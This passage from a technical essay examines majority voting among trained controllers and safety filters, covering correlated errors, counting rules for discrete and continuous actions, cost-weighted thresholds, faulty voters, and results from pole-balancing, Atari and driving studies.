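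They also warn that using different methods can make a two-out-of-three vote worse. This happens in the running example if each of three methods has a different 5% of hard states, and every hard state is hard for exactly two methods. Any two controllers then fail together in only 1.7% of states, compared with 3.2% when all three came from one method. Measuring only these paired failures would suggest an improvement, but the vote errs 5.0% of the time instead of 4.6%. When a state is hard for all three controllers, a third wrong vote does no extra damage because two already decide the outcome. The new arrangement spreads the same number of wrong votes over more states, so more states have the two wrong votes needed for the majority to err.

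### The effective number of votes

A common way to summarise shared errors is to convert a correlated group into an equivalent number of independent voters. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two voters, each with error rate e:

ρ = (P(both wrong) − e²) / (e(1 − e))

It is zero if the errors are independent and one if the voters always err together. In the running example it is 0.52. The share of wrong votes in a group of n has variance

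(e(1 − e)/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

if every pair has the same correlation. Without correlation, the second factor would be one. A correlated group's vote share therefore varies as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. Eight voters with ρ = 0.3 are worth 2.6 by this measure. As n grows, the value approaches 1/ρ, so no group with this correlation is worth more than 3.3 independent voters. Aksu gives the example of a thousand-member committee with a correlation of 0.1, which is worth about ten.

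The ceiling exists because all pairs of voters are equally correlated. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) considers voters arranged in a line, with correlations that shrink as the distance between two voters grows. Eight voters with a correlation of 0.3 between neighbours are worth 4.7 independent ones, and the number keeps rising as the line gets longer. The paper calls this pattern artificial. Controllers trained from random seeds have no such order, so equal correlation is the more natural assumption for them.

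The effective number measures how much the vote share varies, but a safety decision depends on how often that share crosses one half. In the running example, going from three voters to five raises the effective number from 1.5 to 1.6, but the error also rises.

Two groups with the same error rate and the same correlation can respond differently to voting. Suppose each controller in group A errs 40% of the time in a quarter of states and never elsewhere, while each controller in group B errs 70% of the time in one state in 13 and 5% of the time elsewhere. In both groups a single controller errs 10% of the time and ρ is one third, so the effective number is identical at every group size. With three voters, group A errs 8.8% of the time and group B 6.7%. With very many voters, group A's error rate approaches zero, because each controller is right more often than wrong in every state. Group B's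 approaches 7.7%, because the majority is wrong in the one state in 13 where each controller usually errs. The effective number is a useful reminder that eight votes are not eight independent opinions, but a developer needs to know how errors are distributed over states to predict the group's error.

### A limit for very large groups

If the distribution is unknown, one option is to assume a shape for it. A common choice gives each controller a hidden score

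Zᵢ = √ρ W + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ

where W is the difficulty that all the controllers share in a particular state, and εᵢ is controller i's own contribution. Each is a separate draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. A controller is right if its score stays below a cutoff. To make it right with probability p overall, the cutoff must be Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this calculation.

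In a state with shared difficulty W, a very large group is right if each controller is more likely than not to be right. Since the individual contributions are as often positive as negative, that means √ρ W must be below the cutoff. The group errs whenever W is greater than Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ, which happens with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive a lower limit on the error rate of majority voting, which holds however many voters the developer adds. For controllers that are right 90% of the time, with ρ = 0.3, the limit is about 1.0%.

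Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that, under the same model, even the best possible rule for combining votes has this limit, provided that both answers are equally likely beforehand. Suppose 70% of a very large group of controllers vote to continue. Either continuing is correct and 30% are wrong, or braking is correct and 70% are wrong. The votes look the same in both cases. Since good controllers are more likely to have a 30% error rate than a 70% one, the best guess is to follow the majority, but that guess is sometimes wrong.

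The ρ in this formula is the correlation between the hidden scores, while the ρ in the effective number of votes is the correlation between the errors. Aksu uses the same letter for both. With 90% accuracy, a hidden correlation of 0.3 produces an error correlation of only about 0.13. An error correlation of 0.3 requires a hidden correlation of about 0.57, for which the limit is 4.5%. A developer who measured 0.3 from recorded mistakes and put it straight into the formula would expect an error of 1.0%, less than a quarter of that limit. Li and Hai avoid this by first estimating the hidden correlation from the recorded votes, which they do for pairs of language models.

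If p is above one half, the bell-curve model always satisfies the condition under which larger groups are never worse than smaller ones, so it cannot reproduce the group that did best with three voters. A developer who fits it to a few average rates will conclude that extra voters cannot do harm, even if a cluster of very hard states makes them harmful.

### Errors over many steps

The discussion so far has been about single decisions, but a controller makes many. One that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so an error rate of one in 10,000 produces 3.6 errors an hour on average.

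Counting errors is easier than finding the chance of having none. Aksu shows that if a task succeeds only when every step is right, its chance of success is at least one minus the sum of the steps' error rates and at most the reliability of the worst step. The three-voter group from the running example has a 4.6% error rate per step, so its chance of completing a 20-step manoeuvre without error is between 8% and 95%. The exact chance depends on how the errors are related over time.

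If the state at each step were independent of the others, the group would complete 39% of manoeuvres without an error, compared with 30% for a single controller. On a real road, fog at one step usually means fog at the next. If all 20 states in a manoeuvre are easy or all 20 are hard, and errors are otherwise independent from step to step, the group completes 93% of manoeuvres without an error and a single controller 63%, although their error rates per step are the same as before. Five voters complete 95%, more than the group of three, even though they make more wrong decisions in total. The additional mistakes occur in foggy manoeuvres that the group of three would almost certainly have failed anyway. Whether these mistakes matter depends on whether a vehicle can survive one wrong decision in fog but not several in a row.

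The Eckhardt–Lee model assumes that successive inputs are independent. Littlewood and colleagues treat an entire demand on a safety system, including how it develops over time, as a single input. This suits a reactor's shutdown system, whose demands may come months apart. It is harder to apply to controllers that vote at every step, because each vote helps determine the state they all receive next.

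A wrong action can take the system into states that were rare in its controllers' training data. The vehicle that fails to brake is soon much closer to the pedestrian than any vehicle was in that data. The system carries out only the winning action, so a controller that voted to brake ends up in the same unfamiliar state as those that outvoted it. Controllers trained on demonstrations by careful drivers may be especially poor at recovering, because careful drivers seldom get into such states.

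In a simple model, every wrong decision in a familiar state leads to an unfamiliar one, and the vehicle stays in unfamiliar states until the group makes a right decision. Each controller errs 2% of the time in familiar states and 80% in unfamiliar ones, independently at each step. From familiar driving, a single controller enters an unfamiliar state once in 50 steps on average, three voters once in about 840, and five once in about 13,000. The share of time spent in unfamiliar states falls from 9% to 1% and then to 0.1%. But a single controller needs five steps on average to recover, three voters need almost ten, and five need 17. At ten decisions a second, recovery would take half a second with one controller and 1.7 seconds with five.

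## How should the votes be counted?

The formulas for a group's error assume two options and a simple majority. A vehicle usually has more than two possible actions, so different counting rules can select different actions from the same outputs.

### Rules for separate actions

Many controllers estimate each action's value, which is the total future reward they predict if the vehicle takes that action. Suppose four controllers produce the values below for one scene. Controller D's values are ten times as large as the others', which could happen if its developer multiplied every reward by ten.

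| Controller | Continue | Brake | Steer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Four common rules give three different answers.

- In plurality voting, each controller votes for its highest-valued action. Continuing wins with two votes, against one each for braking and steering.
- In rank voting, each controller gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third. Braking wins with five points, against four for continuing and three for steering.
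- Averaging the values gives 5.25 for continuing, 13.25 for braking and 14 for steering, so steering wins.
- Multiplying probabilities requires turning the values into probabilities first. The usual formula, softmax, makes an action's probability proportional to e raised to its value. Multiplying the four probabilities adds the four values in the exponent, so this rule also selects steering.

*Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2015) traces the use of plurality and rank voting in reinforcement learning to *Ensemble Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning* (Wiering and van Hasselt, 2008). Papers in this field usually call the plurality rule "majority voting". *Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning via Social Choice Theory* (Chourasia and Singla, 2019) shows that these voting rules match known election rules; rank voting, for example, is the Borda count.

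Steering has the highest average only because of the scale of controller D's values. If D's values were 1, 4 and 5, the averages would be 3, 4.25 and 2.75, and braking would win. The plurality and rank results would stay the same, because D would still put the actions in the same order. One very bad set of values can dominate an average, but it has only one vote. In *Ensembles of Neural Networks for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Hans and Udluft (2010) suggest this as a reason voting did better than averaging in their pole-balancing tests.

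Controllers that behave identically can still estimate values on different scales. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a group of controllers on one task and gave each one different extra rewards as hints. These hints alter the estimated values but leave the best behaviour unchanged, so the team counted votes for actions instead of averaging values. On two standard test problems, they found no significant difference between plurality and rank voting.

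A large value can also carry useful information. If two controllers slightly favour continuing and a third predicts a reward of −1,000 for continuing because it has detected a pedestrian, a vote selects continuing, while an average correctly selects braking. The large value outweighs the other two in the average, which is also why controller D had too much influence.

Multiplying the controllers' probabilities gives each controller something close to a veto. Controller D gives braking a probability of about 0.00005, so braking loses even though every other controller ranks it first or second. A veto against continuing might save a pedestrian, but an overconfident controller can just as easily veto braking.

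### When the safe votes are split

Plurality voting can select a dangerous action when there are several ways to avoid the danger. Suppose an obstacle blocks the road, and three of seven controllers vote to accelerate, two to brake and two to steer away. Accelerating wins, although the other four controllers voted to avoid the obstacle.

Counting in two stages fixes this. The voter first groups the actions by their safety consequence, and avoiding the obstacle wins by four votes to three. It then chooses between braking and steering. Those two actions are tied, so it can use all seven controllers' rankings of them, including those of the three that voted to accelerate. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) takes this idea further by voting on the danger itself. The sensing subsystems each classify a situation as dangerous or not, and the vehicle treats it as safe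 only if a majority classify it as non-dangerous.

Rank voting sometimes solves the problem without any grouping. If the three accelerating controllers rank braking second, and the other four rank accelerating last, braking wins with nine points against six for each alternative. But the result depends on how finely the designer divides the actions. If the designer replaces "accelerate" with gentle, medium and hard acceleration, and all seven controllers rank them in that order, gentle acceleration wins by 20 points to braking's 17, because it gets points from the four cautious controllers for ranking above the harder versions. Rank voting can therefore favour an action that has been divided into several versions, whereas plurality splits the action's votes among them.

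Grouping requires the voter to predict what the actions will do. Braking avoids an obstacle ahead, but may cause a collision if a lorry is following closely, so the groups have to change with the situation. A mistake in the grouping is a common-mode failure, because it affects the result however well the controllers vote.

### Steering angles and braking forces

Steering angle and braking force vary continuously. Two controllers that both steer left will rarely choose exactly the same angle, so there may be no two identical votes to count. Duell and Udluft (2013) compare several solutions to this problem in *Ensembles for Continuous Actions in Reinforcement Learning*.

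The simplest method is to average the proposed actions, but this can be disastrous when there are two good options. If half the controllers propose steering 20 degrees left around an obstacle and half propose 20 degrees right, the average is zero and the vehicle drives straight into the obstacle.

The median, or middle value, is safer when the number of controllers is odd. If three steer left and two steer right, the median is one of the left turns. When equal numbers steer left and right, the usual median is halfway between the two middle values, which is straight ahead.

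Taking the median separately for each part of an action can fail even with an odd number of controllers. Suppose there is an obstacle ahead, and one controller would pass it on the left at 20 km/h, another would pass it on the right at 20 km/h, and a third would steer straight and stop. Each action would avoid the obstacle, but the median steering angle is zero and the median speed is 20 km/h, so the vehicle drives into it.

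Voting over bins divides the range of each action into equal intervals and selects the one with the most proposals. The vehicle then uses either the centre of the winning bin or the average of the proposals in it. This avoids averaging left turns with right turns, but a bin boundary can split similar proposals. If four controllers propose left turns of 19, 19, 21 and 21 degrees and three propose going straight, a boundary at 20 degrees splits the left turns into two pairs, and going straight wins.

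A density rule avoids fixed edges by selecting the proposal with the most close neighbours. Duell and Udluft give proposal aᵢ the score

dᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖²/r²)

where ‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖ is the distance between two proposals and r sets how close a neighbour must be to count. They rescaled every action to run from −1 to 1 and set r to 0.001, so proposals that differ by 0.003 add almost nothing to each other's scores. With such a small r, the rule rewards little except near-identical proposals. A larger r would recognise looser groups, but if it were too large, it could merge left and right turns.

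Another of their rules, which needs no such setting, repeatedly averages the remaining proposals and removes the one farthest from that average until two are left. It then either averages those two or picks one at random.

Duell and Udluft tested groups of 25 separately trained controllers on two simulated tasks, swinging a pole upright and running a gas turbine. All the voting rules gave similar results. That would be expected if most proposals formed a single cluster, so the tests are weak evidence about how the rules behave when some controllers propose going left and others right.

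Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems, proposes a different structure for decisions such as where the lane is. A primary system makes a prediction, and a guardian checks whether it is valid. If the guardian rejects the prediction, a fallback system's output replaces it instead of being blended with it.

This arrangement can be exactly as reliable as a three-way majority vote on a yes-or-no question. Suppose each of the three systems errs independently with probability e, and the guardian errs by accepting a wrong prediction or rejecting a right one. The output is wrong if the primary and the guardian both err, or if the fallback and exactly one of the other two err. The probability of this is e² + 2e²(1 − e), which is 2.8% when e is 10%, the same as for a majority vote among three such systems.

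### Switching between two good plans

A vote can select a sensible action at every step and still produce a poor sequence of actions. Suppose three of five controllers steer left around an obstacle and two steer right. After the vehicle moves slightly, one controller switches from left to right, and right wins the vote. If the result keeps changing, the vehicle swerves from side to side and may hit the obstacle, which every controller would have avoided on its own.

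Hans and Udluft describe a remedy, which they credit to van Hasselt. The developer selects the controller that has been in the majority most often and lets it act alone. They suggest this for tasks with two equally good routes, where mixing the routes might be worse than following either. The selected controller will follow a consistent plan, but the others can no longer correct its mistakes. It may also share any flaw common to most of the group, since it was chosen for agreeing with the majority.

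Following one randomly chosen controller can also keep the plan consistent. Chourasia and Singla compared plurality voting at every step with picking one member of a ten-member group at random and following it for a whole episode. On four simulated puzzles about finding keys and opening doors, following one member gave average scores of 0.38, 0.47, 0.90 and 0.52, while voting gave 0.37, 0.13, 0.53 and 0.20. These are scores during learning, however, so much of the benefit may have come from better exploration.

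In *The Safety Shell* (2023), several complete driving systems run in parallel, and an arbiter selects one to control the vehicle at every time step. It chooses the most preferred system if safety and comfort allow, and activates a fallback at or close to the last moment when the fallback can still intervene safely. The vehicle never blends two plans. It could still alternate between them, although the order of preference favours staying with one.

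A simpler protection is to require a margin before switching. If another plan must lead by three votes, the vehicle keeps its current plan when the vote changes from 3–2 to 2–3, but switches when it changes to 1–4. The margin should apply only between plans that are still safe, because otherwise it could keep the vehicle on course towards a new obstacle.

Voting can also combine predictions that a single model made at different times. *Vision-Language-Action Model Optimization for Real-Time Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Taherin and colleagues, 2025) presents VOTE, a method for models that predict several future actions from each camera image. If a model predicts eight actions per image, the robot has up to eight predictions for the current moment, one from the current image and the rest from earlier ones. Averaging them all can blend incompatible plans, so VOTE splits them into two groups and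 the robot carries out the average of the larger one. The first group contains the newest prediction and every earlier one whose cosine similarity to it is above 0.5, and the second contains the rest. Cosine similarity measures how closely two predictions match in direction, and is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular directions.

In simulated tests with two robots, the average success rate was 47.1% with the newest prediction alone, 61.6% with a plain average of all the predictions, and 64.5% with VOTE. Most of the gain therefore came from combining predictions rather than from voting specifically. Voting improved on averaging most on one robot's tasks, where it succeeded 58.3% of the time compared with 53.2% for averaging, a difference of about five successes in 96 trials.

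All eight votes come from the same model, so VOTE cannot correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. It can also delay the response to something new. If a pedestrian steps out and the model immediately predicts braking, the seven older predictions are still to continue. VOTE gives ties to the older group, so braking wins only when five of the eight predictions are to brake, which takes four more steps. At 50 km/h and ten decisions a second, a vehicle would travel about 5.6 metres in that time. The group of older predictions can also contain both left and right turns, because VOTE compares them only with the newest prediction and not with one another.

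### Thresholds for unequal costs

A simple majority gives both kinds of mistake the same weight. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* distinguishes a miss, where the system classifies a dangerous situation as harmless, from a ghost, where it classifies a harmless situation as dangerous. A miss may kill a pedestrian, while a ghost usually causes an unnecessary stop. The designer can make one less frequent, but the other more frequent, by changing how many votes are needed to brake.

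Suppose three monitors, programs that only report whether there is danger, each miss 10% of dangers and raise false alarms in 5% of harmless scenes. The table compares two cases with these average error rates. In the first, the monitors' errors are independent. In the second, each monitor misses the danger 80% of the time in the same one-eighth of dangerous scenes, raises a false alarm half the time in the same one-tenth of harmless scenes, and makes no errors elsewhere.

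| Rule for braking | Misses (independent) | False alarms (independent) | Misses (shared difficulty) | False alarms (shared difficulty) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One monitor alone | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 14.3% | 6.4% | 8.8% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% | 11.2% | 5.0% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.01% | 12.4% | 1.3% |

If the controllers' errors are independent, braking whenever any one of them raises an alarm almost eliminates misses but nearly triples false alarms. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* (2025) reports the same threefold increase for a car that brakes whenever its camera, radar or lidar signals it to.

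The best rule depends on how common dangers are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one scene in 1,000 is dangerous and errors are independent, braking when at least one of the three controllers raises an alarm minimises expected harm when a miss is more than about 5,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. Requiring all three alarms is best when a miss is less than about 29 times as harmful, and requiring at least two is best in between.

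Shared difficulty weakens the main advantage of both the strictest and the loosest rule. Braking on any alarm now misses 6.4% of dangers instead of 0.1%, because all three monitors often miss the same ones. Requiring all three alarms produces 100 times as many false alarms as before. The disadvantages of these rules shrink too, since monitors that err together behave more like a single monitor. Braking on two of three alarms is no longer the best rule, however the harm of a miss compares with that of a false alarm. If one scene in 1,000 is dangerous, braking on any alarm is best when a miss is more than about 1,250 times as harmful as a false alarm, and requiring all three is best when the ratio is lower.

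Li and Hai tested how much such choices matter for groups of language models that approved or rejected items in four tasks, such as checking facts and reviewing code. They used half the items to choose the number of approvals required and the other half to measure the loss from the resulting mistakes. The average loss was 60.25 on their scale with a simple majority. When they chose the threshold based on loss, the average was 52.50 if they assumed independent errors and 50.77 if they modelled the correlations between errors. Modelling the correlations changed the selected threshold in 41% of cases. They weighted one kind of error at most four times as heavily as the other, a much smaller imbalance than that between hitting a pedestrian and stopping unnecessarily.

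Voting thresholds also work for graded actions such as braking force. The median of three readings exceeds a limit exactly when at least two of the readings do, and Control Global's *What are your voting system options?* (2022) lists median selection as a voting method. Applying the strongest of three proposed braking forces is equivalent to braking on any alarm, and applying the weakest is equivalent to requiring all three.

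### Ties, missing votes and faulty voters

An odd number of controllers prevents ties only when there are two options, since five votes can split 2–2–1 among three. Harutyunyan and colleagues break ties at random, which is reasonable in a simulation. For a safety decision, the designer can specify that the less dangerous tied action wins. The designer can also keep drawing votes until one answer has a sufficient lead, as is common with language models.

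A voter can also return no decision. *A taxonomy for software voting algorithms used in safety-critical systems* (Latif-Shabgahi, Bass and Bennett, 2004) describes comparisons that count harmless failures separately from catastrophic ones. By that standard, returning no decision can be better than selecting a wrong action if a fallback is ready. A median voter always has a middle value to select, but a majority voter may have no majority. *Smoothing voter* (Latif-Shabgahi, Bennett and Bass, 2003) presents a compromise that selects more correct results than a majority voter but is slightly less safe.

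Some ties contain too little information for any voting rule to resolve. *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection of a Control System* (Ali AP, Babu and John, 2025) presents a voter for aircraft sensors and proves what it can and cannot detect. If two sensors give one reading, two give a very different one, and up to two may be faulty, either pair could be right. Identifying every large error would then require at least five sensors in use. More generally, it requires at least 2f + 1 sensors if up to f of them may be giving undetected false readings.

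When their voter cannot identify a reliable sensor, it marks its output as uncertain and repeats the last good reading, with its age, for a limited number of cycles. This is sensible for a quantity such as air pressure, which changes little between cycles. Repeating a controller's last action is riskier, because that action may have been to accelerate towards what is now an obstacle.

Controllers that are all working correctly can disagree if their votes arrive at different times. *Experience With Synchronous and Asynchronous Digital Control Systems* (Regenie, Chacon and Lock, 1986) describes an experimental F-16 fighter whose three flight computers ran without a common timing signal. The aircraft had nine flight-control failures in 177.2 flight hours. Seven occurred because the computers switched between control settings at slightly different times, so their outputs differed and the system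 declared outputs or whole computers faulty. An experimental F-8 whose computers ran in step had no software-related problems in flight. However, a much simpler backup system on the F-8 also ran without a common timing signal and had no such failures, so timing was not the only cause. Controllers that vote on camera images have a similar problem if one receives a newer image than the others.

A controller may also stop voting. During the Space Shuttle's landing tests, according to NASA, one computer stopped processing as the shuttle separated from its carrier aircraft, and the others voted it out of the group. The designer has to decide in advance how to count a missing vote. Suppose one of the three independent monitors stops voting under the two-of-three rule. If the missing vote counts as "no danger", both remaining monitors must raise the alarm, and the system misses 19% of dangers. If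 it counts as an alarm, one more alarm is enough, and the system misses 1% of dangers but raises false alarms in 9.8% of harmless scenes.

The F-8 changed its counting rule as sensors failed. With three working sensors, it used the middle reading. After one failed, it averaged the remaining two, and after a second failure it used a default value and switched off functions that needed the missing sensor. The same sequence would be unsafe for steering commands, because if one of the last two commands was to turn left and the other to turn right, averaging them could send the vehicle between the two turns.

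A single faulty voter can override any number of correct controllers, so Lyons and Vanderkulk triplicated their voters. *Method and apparatus for implementing a databus voter* (Jackson, 1996), a Boeing patent, gives each of three flight computers its own voter and adds a monitor to each voter. The voters control redundant actuators, the devices that move the aircraft's control surfaces, so the design does not depend on one final voter.

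If a voter has a programming mistake, every copy of it has the same mistake. Ali AP and colleagues addressed this by building their voter in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proving that the code meets every stated requirement. The proof assumes that the hardware delivering the sensor readings to the voter works correctly. A similar proof is much harder for a voter that groups actions by how they affect safety, because the requirements would have to state which actions are safe in every traffic situation.

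## Does voting make trained controllers more reliable?

In most published tests, a voting group of trained controllers does better than its typical member. It much less often beats its best member or a single controller trained with the same resources. Most of these tests measure average reward rather than the number of dangerous decisions.

### Balancing a pole

Hans and Udluft ran one of the clearest tests, in which a controller must keep a pole upright on a moving cart. Ten times a second, the controller pushes the cart left or right or applies no force. Random noise disturbs the force, so the pole falls if the controller never pushes. The controllers were neural networks that learned from recordings of random pushing, in which the pole fell after about six steps.

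The researchers made 50 data sets at each of three sizes (25, 50 and 100 recordings) and trained single networks and groups on them. All members of a group learned from the same data set, but each had its own random starting weights and random split into training and validation data. Some networks had four layers and others had ten. A trained controller counted as successful if it could repeatedly balance the pole for 3,000 steps, or five minutes. The table gives the number of successes out of 50.

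| Controller | 25 recordings | 50 recordings | 100 recordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One four-layer network | 24 | 20 | 37 |
| Vote of 5 four-layer networks | 28 | 38 | 43 |
| Vote of 20 four-layer networks | 34 | 37 | 48 |
| One ten-layer network | 14 | 22 | 24 |
| Vote of 20 ten-layer networks | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Vote of 10 networks of each design | 37 | 43 | 50 |
| Averaged values, 20 four-layer networks | 34 | 35 | 50 |
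| Averaged values, 10 networks of each design | 31 | 39 | 43 |

With 100 recordings, a single network succeeded on 37 of the 50 data sets, a vote of 20 four-layer networks on 48, and the mixed group on all 50. The last two successes could easily be luck, but mixed groups did better than single-design groups of the same size in 11 of 12 comparisons, even though the ten-layer networks were much weaker on their own with 25 or 100 recordings. This fits the theory that networks of different designs tend to make mistakes in different states.

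Averaging the networks' value estimates worked as well as voting when all the networks had four layers. In groups that mixed two network designs, voting did better than averaging in all 12 comparisons. Hans and Udluft suggest that this may be because the two designs produce values on different scales.

Voting did not make up for missing data. With 25 recordings, even a vote among 40 networks, 20 of each design, failed on 11 of the 50 data sets. With 50 recordings, increasing the number of four-layer networks from 5 to 20 changed the number of successes from 38 to 37. If a data set contains too little information about how the pole moves at some angle, every network trained on it is likely to be unreliable there, and adding more networks will not help.

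The average number of steps balanced would have hidden much of the improvement. With 100 recordings, single four-layer networks kept the pole up for an average of 2,852 of the 3,000 steps (95%), yet 13 of 50 failed the test. Voting among 10 such networks gave a slightly higher average than voting among 20 (2,995 steps against 2,992), but it succeeded on three fewer data sets.

### Voters that share their experience

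The pole-balancing networks all learned from existing recordings. When controllers have to gather their own experience, ten trained separately need ten times as much as one, unless they pool it.

*The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* shows that this saving can make each controller worse. The researchers trained groups of ten controllers on 55 Atari games. For each training game, one randomly chosen member played from start to finish, and all ten learned from the result. Each member therefore produced about a tenth of the experience it learned from. For comparison, a single agent of the same design learned from the same total amount of experience but generated all of it itself. After training, the researchers tested each group both with a randomly chosen member playing the whole game and with a majority vote on every move.

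In most games, the individual members scored lower than the agent trained alone. When the members voted, the group outscored them in almost every game, often by enough to make up the loss, but in some games it still scored lower than the single agent. The pattern was similar in simulated movement tasks, where the researchers averaged the members' actions instead of using a vote. Members did worse than a controller trained alone in three of the four tasks.

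Comparing the vote only with its own members would exaggerate its benefit, because sharing experience had already made those members worse. The results are still good evidence that voting itself works. In most games where the group beat the single agent, its individual members did significantly worse than that agent, so the advantage came from the vote rather than from better exploration.

A likely cause is that controllers learn best from the results of their own choices. A controller that overrates a bad move will soon play it and learn from the result. A member that plays only one game in ten has fewer chances to do this, and the other nine members may never try the move.

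To isolate this cause, the researchers trained pairs of agents. The active agent played 90% of the training games and the passive agent played 10%, but both learned from exactly the same batches of data. Any difference between them had to come from how much of that data each had generated. The passive agent did much worse, and the gap was about as large as the one between the single agent and the members of a group of ten. The two gaps also tended to be large in the same games. Group members still did better than the passive agent, which suggests that the variety of their shared experience helped somewhat.

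Several simple remedies did not reliably help. A larger memory for past experience improved results in some movement tasks but not consistently in Atari games. Drawing at least half of each member's training data from its own games did not help either.

Using fewer members, or having all members share the first layers of their networks, made the members more alike and raised their individual scores. But their votes also became less varied, and the advantage of voting over a single member shrank. Members that share most of their network often make the same mistake, which a vote cannot correct. Members sharing three layers scored higher individually than members sharing none, but their vote scored no higher.

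The method that worked best kept the ten networks separate and also trained each to predict the value estimates of the other nine. This improved both the individual members and the vote. On a simulated humanoid, it cut the gap in reward between a member and a controller trained alone from roughly 3,000 to about 500. Fully separate training would avoid the problem altogether but would require ten times the experience, which could be very expensive to collect on a real robot.

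### When voters differ too much

Separate training can also produce controllers that are too different to vote well together. In *SEERL*, Saphal, Ravindran and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce the training needed to build a group by taking all its members from a single run. At regular intervals, they sharply increased the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. This pushed the network away from its current solution, and it settled into another as the rate fell again. They saved a controller at the end of each cycle, then selected a subset whose members performed well and differed from one another in their choices.

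On the Atari game Breakout and a simulated running cheetah, the resulting group outscored groups of separately trained controllers. The separately trained controllers' action probabilities diverged much more, and Saphal and colleagues concluded that these controllers agreed too rarely for majority voting to find a good action. They also compared sets of three controllers on Breakout and found that some diversity was necessary but too much did not help.

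This evidence is indirect because large differences in probability do not always produce different votes. The comparison with separately trained groups also covers only two tasks. But the explanation is plausible for tasks with many good solutions, where five controllers may each have a sound plan and still vote for five different moves.

More variety helped in pole balancing, probably because fewer plans work in that task. When the pole is falling to one side, the cart has to move to that side. Networks that have learned the task agree on this, and those that don't are usually wrong. Voting works best when controllers make different mistakes but have learned the same correct action.

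The electricity-control tests by Pochelu and colleagues add another reason why mixed groups can disappoint. In some groups of four, the controllers shared the same training settings and differed only in their seed, while in others each controller had its own randomly chosen settings, such as network size and learning rate. Each group acted on the average of its members' outputs, sometimes with extra weight for members that had scored well in validation.

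Groups with identical settings were riskier, because bad settings made all four members bad. But a developer needs only one good group. When Pochelu and colleagues judged each approach by the best tenth of 100 groups, they found identical settings more dependable overall. For these groups, giving better members more weight was not clearly better than a plain average. Hans and Udluft had mixed two designs that both worked reasonably well, whereas random settings can easily put a poor controller in a group of four.

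### Better than which single controller?

The size of the benefit depends heavily on what the group is compared with. Pochelu and colleagues chose a fairly demanding comparison. They trained 100 groups of four controllers and compared this with training 400 single controllers and keeping the best. Both procedures use 400 training runs, so the group's advantage isn't simply due to more training runs.

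The median gain of 46% comes from four combinations of simulator and training method, in which the group's reward was 0.98, 1.54, 1.38 and 19.1 times that of the single controller. A ratio as large as 19.1 can arise when the single controller's reward is close to zero. Because the results vary so widely, 46% is a poor guide to the gain on a new task.

The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from combining actions, because the group procedure may have been better at choosing settings. The settings that ranked first among 400 single runs may have benefited from a lucky seed, and some of that luck would have disappeared when the team retrained them with new seeds for the final test. Settings that ranked first with a group of four had already worked with four seeds. Selecting settings by their average performance over four seeds, and then running just one controller, would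 separate the effect of better selection from the benefit of averaging actions.

In the pole-balancing study, better training of a single network might have achieved as much as the vote. Hans and Udluft cite earlier work by Martin Riedmiller, who developed the training method they used. With 100 recordings, his single networks succeeded in 48 of 50 trials, as many as Hans and Udluft's vote of 20 networks. In preliminary tests with 50 recordings, Hans and Udluft's own single networks also improved significantly after a change to one training setting. However, they found that a network's error on the validation data was not enough to judge how well it would balance the pole. A developer with only recordings could not have relied on that error to pick out the good networks, but could have used voting without having to identify them.

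In a newer test, majority voting often did worse than the best single agent. Song, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Weaks Win Single Strong*, trained agents on 13 Atari games, changing only the random seed. The vote's average score was higher than the best agent's in five games and lower in eight. The difference was clearly larger than the variation over five runs only on *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the vote scored 442 and the best agent scored 874.

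These agents had received little training and scored about 4 on Breakout, whereas Saphal and colleagues list a score of 354 for the same basic algorithm after much longer training. The study illustrates a risk of voting among weak agents, because several poor agents can outvote the only competent one. It does not show that groups of well-trained agents would do worse than their best member.

Song and colleagues propose choosing an agent according to the situation. A language model divides each game into a few kinds of situation, and the researchers record which agent earns the most in each. During play, the model identifies the current situation every 30 steps and hands control to the agent with the best record in it. This method had a higher average than the vote in all 13 games and than the best single agent in 12. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs,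 and finding out what each agent is good at requires additional test games. In safety applications, the method would be weak in situations too rare to appear in those test games.

### Voting on whether an action is safe

Safety filters, which are programs that check a controller's actions and correct the unsafe ones, can also vote on whether an action is safe. *Learning Ensembles of Vision-based Safety Control Filters* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2024) tested groups of these filters on simulated driving scenes, including re-creations of real accidents. Each filter received images from six cameras and a proposed velocity, and classified the action as safe or unsafe. Actions in the five frames before a collision counted as unsafe, and nearly all others as safe.

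The team used three training methods (iDBF, SABLAS and DH) and two pretrained image networks (VC1 and CLIP). For each of the six combinations, they trained five filters with different starting weights and settings. An action passed only if more than half the filters voted that it was safe. The table gives some of the results, and its single-filter rows show averages.

| Filter | Safe actions allowed | Unsafe actions caught |
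| --- | --- | --- |
| One iDBF filter with VC1 | 75.7% | 71.1% |
| Vote of 5 iDBF filters with VC1 | 77.1% | 73.1% |
| One DH filter with VC1 | 28.2% | 89.5% |
| Vote of 5 DH filters with VC1 | 23.9% | 98.4% |
| Vote of 10 DH filters, both image networks | 19.0% | 99.5% |
| Vote of all 30 filters | 77.0% | 81.0% |
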